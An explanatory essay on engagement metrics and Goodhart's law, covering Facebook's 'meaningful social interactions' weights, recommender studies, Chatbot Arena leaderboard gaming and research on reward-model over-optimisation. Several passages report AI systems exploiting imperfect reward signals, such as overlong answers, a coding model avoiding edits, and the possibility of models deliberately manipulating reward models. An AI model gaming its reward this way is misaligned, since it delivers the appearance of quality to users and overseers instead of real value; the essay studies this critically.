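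In the scale for the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (The two reports differ on replies to event invitations, which CNN puts at 15 points.) For weaker ties, the points were then multiplied by 0.5 (members of the same group) or 0.3 (strangers). A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units, so an insult could qualify as easily as a condolence. A significant comment between strangers was still worth 9 points (30 × 0.3), nine times as much as an undiscounted like. Yet the surveys had found that people cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction.

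The feed ranked posts by predictions of such interactions. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told publishers to expect less reach and said pages whose posts rarely drew comments would lose the most. He also said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a post that makes people furious gets comments even if it doesn't ask for them.

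#### Rising metrics and worse feeds

The change worked by the company's main measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, but an internal note that CNN saw lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the metrics that rose during 2018. Over the same summer, many users told Facebook in repeated surveys that their feeds had got worse.

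Facebook used MSI as a means of raising other metrics, such as daily use and the number of sessions. In April 2018 it found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more video to keep people coming back, even though Zuckerberg had cited passive video as a problem. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase the number of sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

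Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, made the first well-known complaint about content in the autumn of 2018, when he wrote to Facebook about the success of a post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race, while the company's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local forum site Topix 53%, though such before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of Facebook's change from other causes.

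A Facebook researcher followed up the complaint that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and the researcher analysed 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since upsetting news may attract both. But a publisher that saw the pattern in its own figures had a reason to act on it whatever the cause.

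Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to its new ranking. In an internal Facebook report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks drew the most engagement, and said that they tried to avoid them but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect, though their accounts are better evidence of how they understood the incentive.

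#### Fixes that had to pass the same test

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a boost for posts predicted to attract comments or shares as they passed along chains of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health topics helped to limit false content. These tests are stronger evidence than the complaints because they changed one part of the ranking. Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, made any launch depend on the same metric suspected of causing the harm: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

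In late 2019, Facebook still gave all emoji reactions the same weight. It later cut "angry" from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would drop to zero. A planning document shows that staff had also considered 0.5 and had asked the communications department which number would be more "externally defendable". "Haha" had a different problem, since people in Myanmar took it as an insult under a serious post.

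Meta, Facebook's parent company, began treating political posts separately in 2021. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Meta kept updating, describes tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more to predicted negative feedback. People in the tests said they saw less of what they did not find valuable, and Meta applied the reduced weights worldwide in July 2022. In 2023 it said it was giving more weight to survey-based signals. In January 2025 it announced that it was changing its approach to political content again.

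These changes also affected publishers that had not provoked anyone. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly a decade of data and attributes a loss of news visibility to the ranking changes. The authors note that the effect of any one change is hard to isolate because Facebook often introduces changes gradually and around major elections or the pandemic.

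Meta disputes the picture the leaks suggest. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested it three times before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that research showed some partisan divisions growing for decades before social networks existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower and concerned what its ranking rewarded. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, denied that the company ignores inconvenient research and accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He also argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. That is surely true in general, but he did not discuss the MSI weights, and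 in Stepanov's account the drawback that mattered was a loss of MSI.

### People learn what the system rewards

The Polish party did not need to see Facebook's formula. MSI was a predictable target, meaning that people could tell which kind of behaviour it would reward from what it measured. Companies often want their metrics to be predictable. Soon after YouTube adopted time watched as a metric, it gave creators a report on it so that they could see what held an audience. If a creator finds that viewers leave during a long introduction and cuts it, the metric and the video both improve.

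Other responses raise the metric without helping users, or don't raise it at all. When YouTube moved to watch time, some creators shortened their videos to raise the percentage that viewers finished, and others padded theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that they had misread the target, which was the length of the whole viewing session. In general, adaptation is useful when the easiest way to raise the metric also gives people something better. Under MSI, quarrels and good conversations both earned the points for long comments, but quarrels were easier to start.

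Users adapt too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes people who like and replay niche videos more often than they feel inclined to, because they want to see more of them later. This can give them a better feed, but their likes and replays no longer measure what they enjoy at the moment. Some users also try to influence other people's feeds. In a survey of 100 users, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose. Readers on TikTok have organised to promote marginalised authors whom they believed the algorithm was suppressing.

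Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to study when such campaigns work. In their model, a table records how much each user likes each item. The recommender can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns and uses them to fill in the rest. A pattern's strength is its singular value. For a group of users who all give the same items a rating of 1, this is the square root of the product of the number of users and the number of items.

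Suppose that 100 readers all rate the same three bestsellers 1, and four other readers like only one obscure novel, which they also rate 1. Every other rating is 0. The first pattern has a strength of √300, or about 17.3, and the second has a strength of √4, or 2. If the recommender can only detect patterns stronger than 3, it learns nothing about the four readers and offers them bestsellers. Now 50 of the mainstream readers agree to rate the novel 0.5. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.2, so the recommender detects it and offers the four readers their novel. The 50 mainstream readers still get bestsellers, because they rate those higher. If they had rated the novel above 1, the system would have wrongly recommended it to them as well.

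Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. In the simulation, 80% of the readers whose main interest was the 30 most popular books added one of ten little-known titles, along with earlier books by some of the same authors. A recommender trained on the altered records served the niche readers much better and lost very little overall accuracy. Few real campaigns could enlist so many people, so the result is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it does.

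The campaigners' ratings don't reflect their own tastes, but they improve the recommendations by adding information that the recommender lacked. A platform that measures engagement also benefits, because every insincere rating adds to the total, so it may have little reason to discourage a protest against its own algorithm. Coordinated bad reviews or bots could also change other people's recommendations, but without a comparable benefit to users.

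Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gives developers of language models a public target. The votes produce a ranking that companies cite when they announce a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many variants there privately before a release, and counted 27 from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be expected to be about two standard errors above the variants' true level, or about 20 rating points if the standard error were 10.

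The site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases, and that variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one brings a real gain. Both points have merit. New votes after the release should reduce the part of the score that was due to luck, but they would not remove an advantage that came from choosing the variant whose style voters liked most. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released, and the operators said this was not what they expected of developers. Such tuning may give people answers they enjoy more, but it makes the ranking a poorer guide for someone who needs a model to get a contract or a calculation right.

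## Why does pushing a proxy harder pull it away from what people want?

Votes on Chatbot Arena become a poorer guide to quality once a company tunes a model to win them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, quotes his 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too sweeping, since some ways of raising watch time also improve the video. Whether a measure stays useful as a target depends on why it correlated with the goal.

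In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant describe four ways the link between a proxy and its goal can fail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy matches the goal only roughly. The video with the longest watch time may be excellent, but it is also more likely than most to have kept playing after the viewer left the room.

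In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks what people want over the usual range but not outside it. If the longer answers in a reward model's training data were usually the better ones, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen models trained on such scores write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

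Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, people who enjoy a discussion tend to write long comments, but a feed that provokes long comments doesn't make people enjoy the discussion. Facebook's experience with MSI looks like a case of this. It also shows adversarial Goodhart, in which people game the proxy for their own ends, as some publishers and political parties did.

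### Value plus error

Suppose that a feed's score for a post is the post's true value to the reader plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero. Then

expected value, given the score = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A high score can come from high value or from a large error, and the formula divides it between them in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a post that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the value, its variance is nine times as large, and the same score implies an expected value of only 0.3.

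Even then, posts with higher scores are better on average, so choosing more selectively still helps. Someone who knows the variances can also correct for the discount, which matters when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a new post with a score of 3 and the larger error (expected value 0.3) should rank below an established post with a score of 1 and the smaller error (0.5). Gao and colleagues point out that if true quality falls as the score rises, either the errors break these assumptions or another mechanism is causing the fall.

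### Rare, large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare when a proxy's errors follow a bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors are often small but occasionally enormous, and selecting for high proxy scores picks out the enormous ones.

The table gives the average value of the top-scoring post when a feed chooses from pools of different sizes. The numbers come from an invented example in which the posts' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Where the scoring errors are normally distributed, they also have a standard deviation of 1. In the other two columns, the score is right for 999 posts in 1,000 and 10 points too high for the remaining one, perhaps because the model can't detect a certain kind of misleading title.

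| Posts in the pool | Normal errors | Rare large errors, on posts of average value | Rare large errors, on posts worth 2 points less than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The scores with rare errors have a correlation of 0.95 with value, against 0.71 for those with normal errors, so an ordinary accuracy check would favour them. They also give better results in pools of 10 and 100. But a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing an overrated post, which then wins whatever its quality. When the overrated posts are also worse than average, so that error and value are correlated, choosing the top post out of 10,000 is worse than choosing at random. (The slight recovery in the middle column arises because a pool of 10,000 holds about ten overrated posts, and the score still picks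 the best of those.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how bad the outcome is depends on the tail of the distribution of the error, meaning the gap between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming that error and value are independent. This matters for feeds, where misleading titles are probably more common on bad articles than on good ones.

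Developers of language models usually try to contain such errors with the penalty for drift from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log-ratio ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. Suppose, for example, that the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a billion times and the trained model gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 that comes from always picking the better of two answers from the starting model. Yet if the reward model overrates the worthless answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10.

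### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

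They did this either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.) With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is back down to 1.16. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that score would miss the peak.

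Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same distance. In their experiments, the drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

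Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the shortfall that appears in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, since the proxy has to score answers increasingly unlike those in its training data. This suggests that systems that keep learning have an advantage. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model in each of k rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, β · d · ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

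New labels can't correct a fault that all the labels share. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, because their gold model is right by definition, whereas human raters may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. Similarly, a feed that retrains every hour on new clicks will predict clicks very accurately, but the retraining won't correct for any difference between what people click on and what they want.

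#### What later work has added

Two later studies support the general shape of these curves and add evidence about its causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods without a separate reward model, a family that includes RLHI's pairwise loss. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

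Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address something that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Suppose that the values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data carry no information about the others. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean on average, so the data limit the possible gain. The KL divergence K sets a limit of its own. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the two together give

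gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

The sensible amount of drift therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, and about 95 to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, √M explained only 80%, while plain ln M did almost as well as the predicted form. The exact curve is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They used the proxies only to select among answers that an existing model had written, which gives less scope for new kinds of exploit than training a language model on a proxy. They also did not test human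 preferences.

### Two sets of preferences in one person

A gold score gives each answer one true value, but a person can want something in the moment that she doesn't want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest may have been hoping he would take it away.

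In their model, the user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Items arrive one after another. After each, there is a probability q that she still gets something out of the session, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) items. While her interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and each item costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. When her interest ends she would like to leave, but with probability p the latest item appeals to her impulsive side and she goes on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The averages are

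session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, and she stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises, with v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
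| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. If this is the only thing the platform can change, engagement peaks at the point where the user's net benefit reaches zero.

The platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether she is better off. If her average session grows from 5 items to 10, the content may have become more rewarding (q has risen to 0.9), which would double her net benefit to 20. Or it may have become more moreish (p has risen to about 0.83), which would halve her net benefit to 5. The platform here maximises engagement because it believes that engagement measures her welfare, not because it wants to profit at her expense.

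Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that benefits the user most in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer but gives her less per item. YouTube's tennis fan, hunting for his match, is an example of the second. They stress that moreish content isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. In that case, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

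The model treats what the user's considered side wants as what she really wants, which is a moral choice as much as a psychological one. It also assumes she knows herself well, which is optimistic. A user who underestimates how long she will stay can end up worse off than if she had never opened the app, but in the model this cannot happen on average. The model leaves out preference shift by keeping her preferences fixed.

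### Choices that count the same but matter differently

Engagement can be a poor guide to what people want even when they never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a platform that shows a user two items on each visit, and she takes the one she likes better or neither. A popular item is worth about 1 to everybody. A niche item is worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, so that its average value across users is zero. If one user in 100 is a fan, the item is worth 99 to her.

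When the platform shows two popular items, users choose something on 84% of visits. It could raise a fan's rate to nearly 100% if it identified her, but to find her it has to show niche items to everybody. When it shows one popular and one niche item, non-fans choose something on only 76% of visits. If fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. This loses a benefit of 99 because engagement counts every choice equally, whatever it is worth.

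Besbes and colleagues propose first showing each user one popular item and one niche item. The platform keeps showing both kinds until her choices make it less likely than at the outset that she is a fan, and then shows her only popular items. When fans are very rare, the switch comes after little more than one visit for most users, because a fan would almost certainly have picked the niche item. The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items. A discount factor of 0.99 means the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, so a higher factor gives later visits more weight.

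| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can thus get nearly the highest possible engagement and benefit together, without measuring benefit. An impatient platform sees mainly the downside, which is also mainly what a short A/B test on new users would show.

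The gain of more than 50% comes entirely from the fans. One user in 100 gains about 99 per visit, which averages about 1 across all users, compared with an average benefit of 1.86 from popular items alone. All the other users lose slightly on their first visit or two. In simulations with a less extreme range of tastes, where the platform didn't know that range in advance, Besbes and colleagues again found large benefits with little loss when few people liked the niche items. Their users don't tire of a type of item or change their tastes, though, and there are only two types to explore. A real platform has thousands of niches to try, so exploration would lead to larger losses.

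### What the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a target that omits some of the things people care about. In its example, a feed's designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality, and put only those in the target.

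Suppose the feed starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 17.6. (These starting values are invented.) None of the four can fall below zero. As the system optimises, it takes space from diversity and well-being. Total value peaks at 20, when all four stand at 5, so an early A/B test would show a real improvement. But the target keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. By then the target has risen from 4 to 14.1, while total value has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

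Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles into a final state, everything omitted from the target ends at its minimum. They also prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed target that leaves something out will eventually make people worse off than they were at the start, however well the designers chose what to include. Roughly, the conditions are that increasing one good eventually requires giving up another, that each further trade-off is worse for people than the last, and that something omitted can fall very low.

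### When is a proxy safe enough?

Few proxies could be perfect, but in theory they don't need to be. Their errors can be fairly large if they roughly follow a bell curve and are unrelated to value. The accuracy of the highest scores matters most, because those scores determine what people see. A company should therefore check its top-ranked items separately, since a random sample could easily miss an error that affects one post in 1,000.

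The amount of optimisation must also suit the data. A weak proxy may be good enough for choosing among ten answers but dangerous for choosing among ten thousand. To find the point where more optimisation stops helping, developers need an independent measure of value, even if it is too slow or expensive to train on.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. In the earlier example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1 and the average value per item is always within 0.1 of 3. If the system maximises engagement, the user then loses at most 1.3 of her possible benefit of 10. If p can reach 0.5, the guaranteed limit on her loss rises to 4.1. A library of repair manuals might meet the stricter condition, but a feed of short videos probably wouldn't.

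Goods left out of the target are safe if they can't fall far, or if something holds them steady while the system optimises the rest. People can also keep revising the target to include whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react. Facebook took more than two years to reduce the boost for downstream MSI on civic and health topics, while publishers and parties had adapted within months.

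### What can people know in advance?

The direction of the error is often foreseeable. If a feature of a post or an answer raises its score by more than it raises its value, we can expect to see more of that feature. Facebook gave long comments high points, so its scoring favoured arguments from the start. Cursor's reward for Composer couldn't penalise a missing edit, which made fewer edits a likely result.

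People can also sometimes predict how far a proxy can be optimised before results get worse. Gao and colleagues could estimate the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes, but only after fitting α and β to models of the same kind. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. They also caution that their GPT-3-family models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

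It is much harder to foresee which exploit a system will find. Nothing in Composer's reward indicated that it would avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to expect such surprises from extremal Goodhart, where behaviour can change sharply, with little or no warning, once optimisation leaves the familiar range. Even in the invented pool of 1,000 posts, somebody who knows the error rate can work out that there is a 63% chance of an overrated post, but she would have to read the posts to find out which one it is.

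## Do people endorse what engagement-based feeds show them and do to them?

In theory, engagement can diverge widely from what people want. To find out how much it does on real platforms, researchers have to ask people about their own feeds, or change the feeds and measure the effects.

### What Twitter users thought of the tweets chosen for them

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about their feeds in February 2023, a few months before the service became X. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched a chronological list of the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person had chosen to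 follow.

Each participant then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether it was hostile to the opposing side and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows the differences Milli and colleagues found between the two lists, in standard deviations. A plus sign means the value was higher for Twitter's own ranking.

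| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about her own side | +0.08 |
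| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants liked Twitter's choices very slightly better overall, but they liked its political choices less. Both differences were small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a political tweet from Twitter's ranking would get a lower rating than one from the chronological list about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference in anger was much larger. By the same calculation, the tweet from Twitter's ranking would be the angrier one about 70% of the time.

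Twitter's internal A/B tests had already shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues therefore expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since a company that wants people to return has a reason to put them in a good mood. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger.

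The results on the tweets' content held up when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. But Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. The ranked feed also affects the chronological list, because people often follow accounts they have seen in the ranked feed. Comparing the two may therefore understate the ranking's effect over several years.

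### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each participant. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and took the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This list contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

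Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the opposing side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. So a Democrat's list would lose many of the Republican tweets and the insults to Democrats, but keep the insults to Republicans. Following people's stated wishes could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The new list did not differ significantly from Twitter's in its effect on how readers felt about either side.

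This part of the study was exploratory, and the pool had only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. The participants hadn't asked for this tie-break, though, so it reflects the researchers' judgement about what a feed should contain.

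### Likes and replies point in different directions

Asking about one tweet at a time captures a passing reaction. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with the more lasting values that people say matter to them. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, from a list of 19 basic values such as caring, tradition and personal security.

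For each user, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between her own ranking of the values and how often they appeared in posts from the accounts she followed. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The researchers then looked at which of those posts the algorithm was more likely to put in the main feed. The correlation between users' values and the values it favoured was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

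Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause part of the problem. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, presumably because people often reply in order to argue. A feed that weights replies heavily would then show a user more of the posts she argues with, which would give her more occasions to reply.

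This explanation is plausible but thinly supported. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 65 of these were replies, if replies made up the same 6.8% share that Epstein and colleagues report for engagement as a whole. The high weight Twitter gave replies dates from 2023, and X may have changed it by the time of the study. People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares little about tradition, for example, may still enjoy reading about a village festival.

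### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

News apps often ask new users to choose their interests, so their choices can be compared with what they later read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) makes this comparison using a mobile news app's logs from January to June 2026, which include both chosen interests and clicks for 698 users.

Users' most-clicked category was among their stated interests in 77% of cases. Some categories are popular with nearly everyone, so the match was still 62% when Park gave each user another user's interests at random. He also measured the overlap between a user's stated interests and the three categories they clicked most, by dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. If a reader chooses politics, sport and science but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities, one of the five categories is in both lists, so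 the overlap is 0.20. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when interests were randomly exchanged.

Most clicks had no visible connection with the recommender, so the logs are not evidence that it drew people away from what they wanted. Park could check 11,440 clicks against a list of recommendations from the same day, and only 11.3% were on an article in that list. Lists of the same length drawn at random from all the articles recommended that day would have matched 9.1%. About two thirds of all the clicks came through the app's headline sections.

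The recommendations were also more varied than the articles people clicked on. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicked ones. Part of this gap arises because people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends, but among users with enough data, clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations after Park corrected for this.

Many users had clicked only a few times, and the app kept just the latest version of their stated interests. More importantly, nobody asked users whether they were glad to have read what they clicked. A person who chose "science" in January and read about an election in May may have had a good reason to follow the election.

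### How much use would people rather avoid?

People can also reject some of their own use by taking steps to prevent it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (*Digital Addiction*, 2021).

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they had reached it. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

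In a separate treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, in that using them less makes people want them less later.

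The researchers combined the two results in an economic model. If somebody resists temptation today, her habit weakens and she uses the apps less next month, which weakens the habit further. According to the model, people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a reduction of 31%. This figure is less certain than the 22 minutes, which the researchers measured directly. If a weakening habit were the only influence, the effect of the limits should have grown during the 12 weeks, but it declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues think some participants may have lost motivation. However, most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure than 31%.

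People also differ widely from this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief by the same researchers, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Most said their phones made their lives better, and 19% said worse.

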